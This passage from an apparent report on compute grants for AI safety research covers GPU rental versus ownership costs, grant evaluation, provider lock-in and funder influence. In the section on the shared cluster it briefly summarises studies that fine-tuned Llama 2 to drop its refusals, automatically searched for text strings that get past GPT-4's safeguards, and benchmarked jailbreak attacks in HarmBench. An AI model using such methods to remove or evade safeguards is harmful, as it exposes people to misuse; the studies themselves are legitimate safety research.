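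The commenter proposed that a funder pay the extra bills through a shared account. At $500 a month each, $50,000 would cover eight researchers for a year. If they got even a quarter of the TPU time the commenter estimated, it would be worth $1.2 million at list prices. Few other uses of $50,000 could buy as much compute, provided the researchers can get their code to run.

### Renting or running a cluster

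The LessWrong post had proposed, more ambitiously, that an organisation outside any university run a cluster for alignment researchers. It could pay engineers better than universities do and spare researchers the work of applying for compute and reinstalling their software on each new system. The post also listed problems: decisions about access could become political, some groups already had large university clusters, and nobody had offered to lead the project.

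The commenter thought that a safety organisation had no special skill in running machines and should pay for cloud time. Lauro Langosco found this persuasive in the short term but called relying on Google risky, because the company could end its "charity project" at any time. He thought a shared cluster would be safer in the longer term if enough people wanted one. The commenter replied that the choice for this kind of research was "always heavily skewed towards 'rent'", since researchers would be no worse off than before if Google stopped, whereas a cluster would become obsolete before its owners needed it.

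Researchers can share machines without owning them, as users of the Center for AI Safety's rented cluster do. Whether to own machines depends mostly on how much of the time they will be in use.

Khandelwal and colleagues favoured owning, but they compared Amazon's rental price with a purchase price, which leaves out most of the work of running a machine. Suppose a university buys a server with eight H100s for $300,000. Spheron prices the cards at $25,000 to $35,000 each, and the rest of the server costs extra. If the university uses the server for five years and then gets nothing for it, the purchase costs $60,000 a year. Suppose electricity and cooling cost $12,600 a year (12 kilowatts at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour), a quarter of an engineer's time costs $40,000, and repairs, space and networking cost $15,000. The total is $127,600 a year. If the machine is never idle, it provides 70,080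 GPU-hours a year at $1.82 each.

break-even utilisation = yearly cost of owning ÷ (rental price × 70,080)

| Rental price per H100-hour | Break-even if the server lasts five years | Break-even if it lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| $2.98 (Spheron) | 61% | 80% |
| $3.92 (Sarı's median) | 46% | 61% |
| $5.19 (AWS, reserved) | 35% | 46% |
| $6.88 (AWS, on demand) | 26% | 35% |

For a group that keeps its GPUs busy half the time, owning them is cheaper than renting from AWS but more expensive than renting from Spheron. So the commenter's "always" is too strong, at least at 2026 prices. The advice is still good for a small group that needs many GPUs for two weeks and then none for two months.

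A larger cluster lowers the break-even point. If one engineer on $160,000 looks after ten such servers, each server costs $103,600 a year, and the break-even point at the median price falls from 46% to 38%. Having many users should also leave fewer idle hours, but they tend to want the machines at the same time. Gil and Jha describe researchers who value their own machines because they can count on them before a conference deadline, and groups that pool GPUs and agree whose deadline takes priority.

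The loss of value is the hardest cost to predict. SemiAnalysis reports that the one-year contract price of an H100 rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. In 2025 most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop as newer chips arrived. A renter on a one-year contract pays for idle hours, as an owner does, so utilisation doesn't affect the comparison. A year of eight H100s would have cost about $119,000 at the October price, slightly less than owning them, and $165,000 at the March price. The cheaper option changed from renting to owning within five months, and it could change back. Sarı's median for chips from before 2020 fell by 40% in two years.

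### Overheads and purchasing rules

A university's overhead charges can matter more than any of these prices. Universities add these charges to much of what a grant pays for, to cover costs such as buildings and administration. In the United States, federal rules generally exempt large equipment purchases from the charges, but not cloud services. Donated credits usually avoid them because no money passes through the university.

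At a 50% overhead rate, a $50,000 cash grant leaves $33,300 for cloud time, which buys 8,500 H100-hours at the median price. The same amount in AWS credits buys 9,600 at the reserved price, so the credits are now the better award, as long as few of them expire. If the student could rent from Spheron, the cash would buy 11,200 hours and again be the better award. Many foundations cap overheads at 10 or 15%, which also shifts the comparison back towards cash.

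But she may not be allowed to use the cheapest company. Universities often require competing quotes for large purchases, or have contracts with only one or two cloud companies. A new supplier may need security and legal checks that take months. If AWS is the only approved seller, she would have to spend any cash for cloud computing there anyway, so AWS credits are worth nearly as much to her as that cash.

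The exemption for equipment encourages researchers to buy. Many universities also encourage it by paying for electricity and floor space centrally, since professors who never see those bills will think owning is cheaper than it is. Staff costs can be overlooked too. The LessWrong post lists hiring rules and engineers' pay among the obstacles at universities, and Gil and Jha found graduate students replacing failed machines and updating software instead of doing research. Without the engineer, the example server would appear to cost $87,600 a year, and the break-even point at the median price would fall to 32%, but those figures leave out the time students spend maintaining the server.

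## Have compute grants led to more or better safety research?

Compute grants have almost certainly made some safety papers possible, but no funder appears to have measured how many. Programmes usually count every paper they supported, including those the researchers would have written anyway. The evidence is better in other sciences, where more compute has led to more papers, though not always better ones.

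### What the programmes report

The Center for AI Safety (2024) credits its cluster with 109 papers, 77 of them published in 2024, and more than 4,000 citations by the end of that year. That is about 37 citations per paper, though a few famous papers probably account for many of the citations. Citation totals differ by date because the count on the cluster's Google Scholar page keeps rising. The center's *CAIS Field Building* page gave no newer total in November 2026.

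Acknowledgements make papers from the cluster easier to find, but not everyone names their funders. Hao and colleagues found details of funders in only 15% of papers on foundation models, although the AI model they used to read the papers probably missed some.

Through its Accelerating Foundation Models Research programme, which has since ended, Microsoft gave academics access to AI models on its cloud. One of the programme's three goals was to align AI with human values. Microsoft's *AI for All* counts 200 projects at universities in 15 countries, but that figure doesn't show what researchers did with the access. Microsoft's *AFMR Responsible AI* lists related papers under individual projects, but the programme's main page, *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, gives no total.

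The Alignment Project made its first awards only in February 2026, so it has few results yet. An early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came out in September 2026, funded by the project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. (Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.) The researchers used AI, under supervision, to help devise and run experiments and to draft parts of the paper. If such help lets everyone write papers faster, a rising number of papers will be even weaker evidence of what a grant achieved.

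### Three papers from the shared cluster

The cheapest of these experiments hardly needed a cluster. Pranav Gade and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. This cost a few hundred dollars, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page. At the $2.21 an hour that AWS charges to reserve an A100, $300 buys about 136 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on four GPUs. A typical academic laboratory could have afforded that. The low price also made the result worrying, because almost anyone could remove the safeguards. The work came up in the US Senate's discussions of AI policy.

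Andy Zou and colleagues found an automatic way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Their program searched for a string of odd-looking text that, when added to a harmful request, made a model likely to comply. They ran the search on two open-weight models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and found the strings also worked on some commercial models. The larger model takes up 26 gigabytes, so one A100 can hold it. A group with four GPUs could probably have found the basic result, though more slowly. A cluster would have helped most with the trial and error of developing the method, which published papers seldom describe in full.

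HarmBench, a standard set of tests for automated attacks on language models, made more use of a cluster. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and found that no attack or defence worked in every case. A smaller study couldn't have supported such a general conclusion or given later researchers as many results to compare with their own. According to the Center for AI Safety, the American and British AI safety institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This is better evidence that the work was useful than a citation count.

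But HarmBench is weak evidence that giving compute to outsiders helps research, because two of the center's leaders, Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote it. The center would presumably have found GPUs for its own staff without a grant programme.

### Why a list of papers does not measure the effect

Strong research groups win grants and would have written good papers without them, so comparing them with groups that didn't win can overstate the effect of the grants. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, found a similar problem when they studied the first digital computers at American universities. Researchers who used the computers received 4.3 times as many citations as those who didn't, even after adjusting for differences such as field. But after controlling for author, subject and year, papers that used a computer had only about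 20% more citations than others. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers a researcher's whole output and the second a single paper, but attributing the whole of the first gap to computers would still have been badly wrong.

Several funders can also count the same paper. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), which is about models that tell users what they want to hear, acknowledges six sources of research funding, five sources of other resources (including the Swiss AI Compute grants) and a fellowship. If all twelve reported the paper as a result, adding up their totals would count it twelve times. If one had dropped out, the others might well have covered the gap.

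Bundled grants also make the effect of compute hard to isolate. If a team does well with the Alignment Project's cash, compute credits and expert advice, nobody can tell from its papers whether the credits were responsible.

### What might an additional paper cost?

A funder would ideally know the cost of each paper that exists only because of its grant:

cost per additional paper = yearly cost ÷ (supported papers × share that would not otherwise exist)

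The Center for AI Safety hasn't published the cost of its cluster. Khandelwal and colleagues reported an Amazon price of about $650,000 for eight A100s over five years. At that rate, 256 A100s would cost about $4.2 million a year, and 80 would cost about $1.3 million. It isn't clear whether the center had closer to 256 or 80 in 2024, when the cluster supported 77 papers.

| Assumed yearly cost | Per supported paper | Per additional paper, if a quarter would have appeared anyway | Per additional paper, if three quarters would have appeared anyway |
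|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million (80 A100s) | $17,000 | $23,000 | $68,000 |
| $4.2 million (256 A100s) | $55,000 | $73,000 | $218,000 |

The estimate varies by a factor of three depending on the guess about how many papers would have appeared anyway, and by about as much depending on the size of the cluster.

With 256 GPUs, the cluster would have provided about 29,000 GPU-hours per paper. That is nearly twice what it took to pretrain one *Deep Ignorance* model, and most safety papers need far less. So the cluster was probably smaller for at least part of the year, or many of the hours went unused or were spent on unpublished experiments.

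The table also leaves out the researchers' time. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, a typical project had four contributors and took about four months. If each worked full time and cost $5,000 a month, their pay would come to $80,000, more than the compute in all but one cell of the table. Without the grant, they might have spent those four months on a different paper, so the grant may not have increased the number of papers they wrote.

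A grant can improve a paper that would have appeared anyway, for example by paying for five training runs instead of one. The calculation doesn't count such improvements, although they may be the most useful thing many grants provide.

### Evidence from other sciences

*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) is the most relevant causal study. It examines XSEDE, a programme that gave researchers in the United States time on supercomputers until 2022. A committee first decided how much compute each accepted project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so staff then used a formula to cut the awards. The cut depended on the committee's recommendation, how much of the project's money came from the National Science Foundation, and how busy the machines were that quarter.

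Two similar projects could therefore receive different shares of what they needed simply because one had applied in a busier quarter. Boudou and McKeon used these differences to estimate the effect of compute:

log(papers) = effect × share of recommended compute received + controls

The controls include the two project characteristics in the formula, the project's field, and its starting year. Across 711 projects, researchers who got ten percentage points more of their recommended compute wrote about 15% more papers. That is about one extra paper, since the average project produced 6.4. It took a lot of compute, because a tenth of the average recommendation was about four million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), though a few huge projects probably raise that average.

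The extra papers weren't clearly better. They appeared in journals of about the same standing, and average citations didn't change significantly, though each project's least-cited paper tended to do worse. But researchers with more compute chose different subjects. Their topics were about 5% less popular with other XSEDE users, and their most adventurous papers differed more from their own earlier work. This is some of the best evidence that a shortage of compute affects what scientists choose to study, an effect that is hard to detect with surveys.

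The 15% may be too high, because Boudou and McKeon counted only papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers had reported to it. Someone whose award was cut could have finished a paper on another machine without mentioning XSEDE, and Boudou and McKeon would not have counted it. They argue that supercomputers have few substitutes, which would limit this problem. They contrast their result with Jacob and Lefgren's finding that US medical grants had only a small effect on publications, apparently because researchers who missed out found money elsewhere. Boudou and McKeon also left out 230 projects for which they found no papers, so their study can't show whether more compute would have helped such projects publish.

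Aldighieri and Malpassi studied a much bigger change, the arrival of the first computers at 184 universities. The machines were so expensive that similar universities got them years apart. New York University installed a UNIVAC I in 1952, and the manufacturer donated the same model to the University of Chicago in 1958. They compared subjects that had relied on manual calculation with subjects that hadn't, and checked whether the gap between them grew faster at universities with a computer than at those that didn't have one yet.

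After ten years, output in the more calculation-heavy physical sciences had risen by about 15% relative to the less calculation-heavy ones, and citations per paper by about 22%. In the social sciences, the figures were 10% and 32%. In this case, both the quality and the quantity of research seem to have increased, perhaps because scientists already knew which problems they would solve if they could do the calculations.

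*Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon and Ngo, 2014) is less encouraging. It found that universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science. The history result is a reason for caution about crediting the supercomputers, since few historians use them. Universities that can afford a supercomputer probably have other advantages.

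#### Would alignment research respond in the same way?

Alignment researchers would probably gain less than XSEDE's users from a small increase in compute, because many of them can work at a smaller scale. A large physical simulation often has to run at full size on a single machine, whereas someone studying reward hacking can usually start with a smaller model. The XSEDE study compared researchers who had more compute with researchers who had less, so it can't measure the effect of giving suitable GPUs to a student who had none. That effect could be much larger.

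Language-processing research is closer to alignment, but the evidence there is only correlational. Chen and colleagues found that 14.5% of papers in the top fifth for hardware were among the most-cited 10%, compared with 9.1% of other papers. Stronger groups tend to have better hardware, so compute probably explains only part of the difference.

If the early computers are a good guide, grants will help most with experiments that researchers already know how to run but can't afford, such as pretraining on filtered data or repeating an expensive training run. Credits for work that a group could do on its own four GPUs would probably add much less.

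### How a programme could measure its own effect

A funder could measure the effect of its grants by choosing some of the winners by lottery. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60. It could instead have funded the best 40 outright and drawn the other 20 at random from the next 40. It would have lost little, because reviewers can rarely rank proposals of similar quality reliably. Chance alone would have decided who got a grant in the second group, so the institute could have compared its 20 winners with its 20 losers two years later.

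The comparison would be imprecise, though. Suppose the losing projects produce three papers each on average, with a standard deviation of two. With 20 projects in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 papers, so the institute could detect an increase of 40% or more but would probably miss one of 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% increase, it would need about 310 projects in each group. No safety programme funds that many at once, so several funders would have to pool their results over several years.

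Without a lottery, a funder can compare applicants just above and just below the funding line. The proposal ranked 60th may get a grant and the one ranked 61st may not, though they are probably about equally good. But the comparison works only if the funder sticks closely to its ranking. In the Alignment Project, each funder could apply its own criteria, so there may not have been a clear line. The comparison also uses only the few projects close to the line, which makes it even less precise than the lottery.

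Neither method separates compute from the rest of a grant. The funder could isolate the effect of compute by giving every winner the same cash and advice, then assigning extra cloud credits by lottery among those who asked for them.

The Center for AI Safety could learn something about the effect of its compute without a lottery by copying XSEDE's procedure. Its staff could record how many GPU-hours each project needs before checking how busy the cluster is, then cut all requests by a fixed formula when there isn't enough compute. Or they could approve two similar groups of projects in February, start one right away and the other in June, and compare them over those four months. Both groups would eventually get access.

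Whichever method a funder uses, it should follow up unsuccessful applicants as carefully as successful ones and count all of their work, not only the papers that thank the funder. It could also ask every applicant to list their planned experiments and later check which ones they ran. That would credit negative results and repeated runs that made a finding more reliable.

Even a good trial would miss some benefits. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* examined the gradual opening of secure centres where economists can use confidential US government data. Researchers who came across the resulting work took up related topics and methods even when they hadn't used the data themselves. Similarly, if a lottery winner builds something like HarmBench and releases it, the losers can use it too. Their research would improve, so comparing winners with losers would understate the grant's effect.

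## What happens when a project depends on one provider?

A project that depends on one provider is usually easier to run, until the researcher wants to leave or the provider withdraws something. Leaving takes money, time and rewritten code, a problem known as lock-in. Most alignment researchers can move their files fairly cheaply. Moving code takes a lot of work mainly when it depends on an unusual chip. If a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can't replace it.

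### Why choose one provider anyway?

Every new system takes time to learn. Gil and Jha report that students who have set up their research on a laboratory's own machines have no easy way to move to national supercomputers, and that researchers often don't think the effort is worthwhile. If a student needs three weeks to learn a system, she loses almost a quarter of a three-month project. Learning a second provider's system could take her another three weeks.

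A second provider also means a second application. Shared machines often require a proposal that describes the experiments and the expected results, and Gil and Jha point out that AI researchers find both hard to predict because their work is so exploratory. Researchers with one large award only have to make these predictions once.

Companies may also give more to researchers who agree to use a particular product. Amazon's $110 million Build on Trainium programme supports university research on Trainium, its own AI chip, and Amazon built a research cluster of 40,000 chips for it. Researchers receive credits, technical support and teaching materials, according to TelecomTalk's *Amazon Invests USD 110 Million to Boost AI Research*. Individual grants can reach $500,000, and partner universities can receive up to $11 million, according to Data Phoenix's *Amazon's Build on Trainium will allocate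 up to $110M in credits*.

In August 2026 Saadia Gabriel, an assistant professor at UCLA, won $250,000 in Trainium credits, her largest grant up to then, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA researcher awarded $250,000 grant to increase AI accessibility* (2026). She is building speech and language models for people in Africa, which isn't safety research, but a safety researcher would face the same choice, and few academics could turn down $250,000 in credits because they preferred a different chip.

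AWS quotes MIT researchers who used 32 Trainium machines for more than 180 experiments on medical AI and cut their total training time from months to weeks. AWS picked the testimonial, so it is weak evidence that Trainium is better than other chips. A group that had been sharing four GPUs would still gain a lot from 32 machines of almost any kind.

### Moving code to another chip

Trainium is available only through Amazon, whereas nearly every cloud company rents out NVIDIA chips. A researcher whose code runs on NVIDIA GPUs can move from AWS to Google or a smaller company and change little except the set-up. If her code depends on Trainium, she has to rewrite part of it before she can run it anywhere else. The choice of chip therefore affects lock-in more than the choice of cloud company does. It also affects which other grants she can use, since the Center for AI Safety's cluster and NVIDIA's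 promised compute in Britain both run on NVIDIA chips.

Most researchers write their models in PyTorch or JAX, two free software libraries. The library runs each operation through software made for the chip, such as CUDA for NVIDIA's GPUs, XLA for Google's TPUs or Neuron for Amazon's Trainium. A model that uses only common operations can often run on all three chips with small changes, but the rest of a project is harder to move.

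| Part of the project | What changes when it leaves NVIDIA GPUs | How much portable libraries help |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training loop | Commands that refer to NVIDIA devices, and any operations the new chip doesn't support | A lot |
| Input sizes | The software usually prepares the model for fixed sizes, so shorter texts need padding | Somewhat |
| Splitting work between chips | Different communication software, and often a different way to divide the model | Somewhat |
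| Recording activations | The researcher may have to specify in advance which ones to keep | Somewhat |
| Custom kernels | Someone has to write them again | Very little |
| Numerical results | Rounding differs slightly, so the researcher has to repeat some old experiments | Not at all |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. FlashAttention, one of the best known, speeds up the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. Its NVIDIA version won't run on Amazon's Trainium chips. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used their Amazon grant to work on a Trainium version, using the company's Neuron Kernel Interface, which Amazon says gives direct access to the chip's instruction set.

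That may well be true for people who study how to make chips run faster, but an alignment researcher usually just wants the kernel to work. According to CIO Dive, Amazon asks grant recipients to release their code as open source. This helps other Trainium users, but a kernel written for Amazon's interface still runs only on Amazon's chips.

Interpretability researchers have a further problem with TPUs and Trainium, because software for these chips usually compiles the model into a single efficient program before running it. The compiler merges operations to save time, and the merged version may never store the activations a researcher wants. She can request them as outputs, but each new request may require another compilation and slow the model down. On an NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time, so she can stop at any layer and read or change the activations. TPUs and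 Trainium are therefore better suited to long training runs than to short experiments with probes.

Different chips can produce different rounding errors because they add up numbers in different orders. The differences start out tiny but can grow over thousands of training steps. If a student trains one model on Trainium and the comparison model on NVIDIA GPUs, she can't be sure that a small difference between them comes from her experiment. She has to train both on the same type of chip, which may mean repeating work she has already paid for.

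Keeping the code portable from the start avoids much of this but also takes time. Suppose maintaining a version that runs on NVIDIA GPUs takes a student one week, and a rushed rewrite later would take eight. The extra week is worthwhile if the chance of having to move is more than one in eight. The chance probably isn't that high for a three-month project with the credits already in the account, but it is likely to be much higher over a whole doctorate.

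### Moving the files

Cloud companies let customers upload data for free but often charge them to copy it out. The three largest have offered universities discounts on these transfer charges, with conditions that can cause unexpected problems for a small laboratory.

AWS's *Data egress waiver available for eligible researchers and institutions* describes a discount on data egress fees of up to 15% of a customer's total monthly spending. AWS says this is several times what its research customers typically need. Customers have to request the discount, and most need to connect through a research network or a dedicated line. Google Cloud's *Data transfer waiver* has the same 15% limit but excludes pay-as-you-go customers, such as those who pay by credit card. Google also requires at least 80% of the data to travel over research networks or direct connections.

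Microsoft's *Azure Internet egress wavier for academic customers* (2016) announced a waiver with a stricter condition than Google's. Transfer charges had to be below 15% of the bill to qualify at all. UW–Madison's *GCP* gives the example of a $1,000 bill that includes $250 in transfer charges. Google waives $150 of those charges, so the university pays $850. Under Microsoft's 2016 rule, it would have paid the full $1,000.

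The discount may also depend on who opened the account. At Stanford, it covers accounts under the university's own agreement with AWS, according to Stanford University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the AWS Data Egress Waiver*. A student who puts donated credits into her own account might not get the discount.

#### An example with 200 checkpoints

Suppose a student pretrains two 7-billion-parameter models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. She saves each model 100 times during training so that she can later find out when it learned something dangerous. Training takes 16 bytes per parameter, but a saved copy, or checkpoint, that she can resume training from takes only 14, because the software can recalculate the two bytes of gradients.

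7 billion × 14 bytes = 98 gigabytes per checkpoint

200 × 98 gigabytes = 19,600 gigabytes

19,600 × $0.087 per gigabyte ≈ $1,705

The price is roughly what Microsoft charges. Suppose she has a discount like Google's and copies everything after training has finished, when her only other charge is $450 for storage. The discount covers 15% of her $2,155 total bill, or $323, and she pays the remaining $1,382 of the transfer charge. If she copies the files in a month when her other charges come to at least $9,700, the discount covers the whole transfer. She should therefore copy them while the GPUs are still running, provided the company counts spending from credits towards the total.

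She could also save only the parameters, which take two bytes each. The 200 checkpoints would then fill 2,800 gigabytes and cost about $244 to move. She could run and probe every one of them but not resume training from them. Keeping everything needed to resume from just the two final checkpoints would add about $15.

Copying all 19,600 gigabytes would take about 44 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Making the files usable could take longer. Training software often splits a checkpoint into pieces that match the number of chips, and another program may expect different names or a different layout. After converting the files, the student would have to check that each model still gives the same outputs.

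Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that transfer charges hardly affect whether customers leave, although the charges get a lot of attention from regulators. They cite a report for the European Commission that put one-time transfer costs at less than 1% of yearly cloud spending. Reorganising data and running two systems during the move cost more. The example supports their argument, since even the full $1,705 is only 3% of the roughly $57,000 it would cost to train the two models at AWS's reserved price for A100s.

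#### What regulators require

From 12 January 2027, cloud companies in the European Union will not be allowed to charge customers for switching providers, including for the related data transfers. Until then they may pass on their costs, according to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*. The Commission has proposed amendments to the Data Act, which contains the ban, but Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the ban as staying in place.

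The ban still allows a provider to charge for transfers when a customer uses two clouds in parallel, and to impose a proportionate penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025). A laboratory that trains models on one cloud and analyses them on another might therefore keep paying for transfers. Google has already made such transfers free for customers in the EU and UK, Computer Weekly reports.

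The Data Act also requires companies that rent out basic computing to help a departing customer get comparable results from the new service, but only for features that both services share. That presumably wouldn't oblige Amazon to make a kernel written for Trainium work on an NVIDIA GPU.

On 8 December 2026 the Commission brought AWS and Microsoft's Azure under a second law, the Digital Markets Act. They have six months to comply and could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The Commission says proprietary technical features make it hard to switch providers (Woollacott, 2026, *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA*). Researchers are more likely to have trouble with these features than with transfer charges. It is too early to know what will change, and the Commission is still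 investigating how well the Act works for cloud services.

Britain has relied on voluntary commitments, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted from Amazon and Microsoft in March 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had stopped charging customers to move their data to another provider and had begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals'. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across several clouds, and plans another review in spring 2027.

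In 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft all introduced some form of free data transfer for customers leaving their clouds. Google's original offer required customers to end their deployment within 60 days, CIO Dive reported, while AWS let them keep their accounts. Google's offer would therefore have been of little use to a researcher with eight months of Google credits left.

These rules and offers cover data and services, so they don't let a researcher move her credits. If she leaves AWS with $30,000 in unspent credits, she can take her files to Google but not the credits.

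### When a hosted model disappears

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained to write code. OpenAI had offered Codex as a free test product since 2021, and researchers had come to rely on it. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an AI Snake Oil article, found 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. It also says that "hundreds" of papers would become impossible to reproduce, which is more than it counted. The search would have missed papers that used Codex without naming it in the abstract, but it may also have included some that only mentioned it.

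OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-3.5, but that didn't help anyone checking a published result. If a method had worked with Codex and then failed with GPT-3.5, nobody could tell whether the original paper was wrong or the change of model had caused the failure. The advice was reasonable for people who wanted help with programming, though AI Snake Oil noted that GPT-3.5 was worse at some tasks.

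After complaints about its plan to shut down Codex, OpenAI said it hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI decided who qualified. It offered access only "for a limited period of time" and didn't say how long. This was better than nothing for a student partway through a paper, but almost useless to anyone who might want to check that paper five years later.

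One unsympathetic reply in a discussion begun by jkronand (2023) said that academics should use open-source software, and that OpenAI's models were not open source. Following this advice in 2023 would often have meant using a much weaker model. It is much easier to follow now that the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

#### Models that change without disappearing

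A developer can also replace a model while keeping its name. OpenAI offered dated versions to avoid this problem, but in 2023 it guaranteed each one for only three months. A large conference can take four months to review a paper, so a version could disappear before the reviewers finished.

Old versions of a model are useful for finding mistakes as well as for repeating results. In the prime number test that Michaelov and colleagues cite, GPT-4 seemed to get much worse between March and June 2023. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime. They added numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version had tended to answer "prime" to everything and the June version "not prime". Neither version did the task well. They could discover this only because both versions were still available.

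Some recent alignment results could become impossible to check. If OpenAI stops running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, nobody outside the company will be able to test the versions fine-tuned for the persona-model study. The study's two Qwen models will remain usable as long as someone keeps a copy.

Developers now make firmer promises than OpenAI did in 2023. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In November 2025 it also promised to keep the parameters of every model it had released publicly for as long as the company exists, so it could bring back an old model for an important replication. But it didn't promise to keep every model running or to grant such requests, so a researcher still can't count on access.

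A researcher can save every prompt and answer and record the exact model version. Others can then check her analysis after the model is no longer available, although they can't run new prompts on it. She can also repeat the main experiment on an open-weight model, which won't prove the original result was right but gives later researchers a result they can test.

### When support ends early

Programmes shrink, close and change who can apply. The Center for AI Safety's cluster got smaller, and Microsoft's programme for academics ended. In both cases, researchers who had planned to apply again had to look for compute elsewhere.

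Public money can also stop suddenly. In July 2025 the Trump administration froze $584 million in research grants to UCLA, according to the Daily Bruin. A federal judge restored most of them in August and September, but a laboratory that pays for cloud time by the month could have lost access to its machines in the meantime. Gabriel said that all her funding now comes from industry, and that this is becoming more common in computer science. Industry funding would leave her less exposed to another freeze but more exposed to cuts in companies' research budgets.

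A provider can also delete an account by mistake. In May 2024 a configuration error at Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, including the copy in a second location. UniSuper could restore its systems partly because it kept backups with another company. A research group that stores all its checkpoints in one account could lose years of work the same way.

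Other risks are easier to imagine than to document. For example, an automated system might suspend a safety researcher's account because it mistakes her tests of harmful requests for real misuse. Even if the provider restored the account after two weeks, she might miss a conference deadline.

The most predictable problem is that a doctorate lasts longer than most awards. Suppose a student starts a four-year project with credits that last one year. She would need three renewals, with a 70% chance of getting each one.

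0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

If she started with awards from two unrelated providers, each with the same odds, there would be a 57% chance that at least one lasted all four years. That is a big improvement, though she would have to learn two systems and report to two donors. The 57% figure holds only if the providers decide independently, but in 2026 GPUs were scarce across the industry, which gave every cloud company a reason to cut back on free credits at the same time.

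Whatever happens to the credits, the student can at least keep a copy of the work she has already done. The parameters of all 200 checkpoints in the earlier example would fit on one ordinary hard disk.

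## Does a provider's support influence what researchers study and publish?

A provider that gives compute without asking for a say in the results probably affects which questions researchers study more than which answers they publish. No study seems to have measured either effect for compute grants in AI safety, so the evidence comes from related fields. In social media research, scientists with ties to the platforms are over-represented in work on users' behaviour and under-represented in work on the platforms. In medicine, company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do.

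Suppose a company gives a laboratory $50,000 in API credits to study its chatbot. The company may have picked this laboratory because it liked the topic. The researchers may then choose experiments they can run through an API, such as measuring how often the chatbot flatters people, over studies of the chatbot's internals. If they hope for more credits next year, they may play down an embarrassing result. The company's terms of use may also forbid some tests. Each of these influences would produce different evidence.

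| Kind of influence | How someone could check for it |
|---|---|
| The donor chooses the topics | Compare the topics of successful and unsuccessful applications |
| Researchers choose what the donated tools make easy | Compare what they study before and after a tool becomes available |
| Researchers avoid offending a donor they need again | Compare planned experiments with published ones, in groups that do and don't need a renewal |
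| Contracts or terms of use restrict tests or publication | Read them, and find out how often the company enforces them |

### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, tobacco companies set up a council to fund independent research. By 1986 it reported more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Many of the papers were good science, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, turned down proposals acknowledging that smoking was dangerous. They preferred research into other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

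This could work without the council falsifying anything. The companies could also point to the grants as proof of good faith. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla then looked for financial ties in computer science. They checked 267 professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and could classify the research funding of 149. Of those, 52% had received grants or awards from a large technology company, as had 58% of the 33 who had written about AI ethics. If past jobs, internships and student funding also count, 32 of those 33 had a financial tie.

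These figures show that ties are common, but not that companies were trying to win over their critics. By the same counts, 58% of AI professors in general also had direct funding, so the companies may simply have been funding AI research, some of which was about ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies intend to distort research, but they point out that the tobacco companies' intentions became public only because of lawsuits.

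The comparison with tobacco funding is weakest for safety research. The tobacco council avoided proposals to study the harm its donors' products did, whereas safety funders ask for such proposals. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, releases open-weight models and invites research on how dangerous such models could become.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker argues that AI research depends so heavily on a few companies' data and compute that they can shape what the public knows about AI. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. She accuses the companies that control these resources of silencing some critics and co-opting others, partly by "funding and elevating their weakest critics", often ethics groups that take the industry's power for granted and ask only how to govern it.

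Some grants may lead to capture, but this is hard to test because people can cite both a refusal to fund critics and a decision to fund them as evidence of it. The argument would be stronger if companies paid for research on repairing their products but regularly turned down equally good proposals on whether to release those products at all. Rejected applications would show whether this happens, but funders seldom publish them.

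### Do companies choose the topics?

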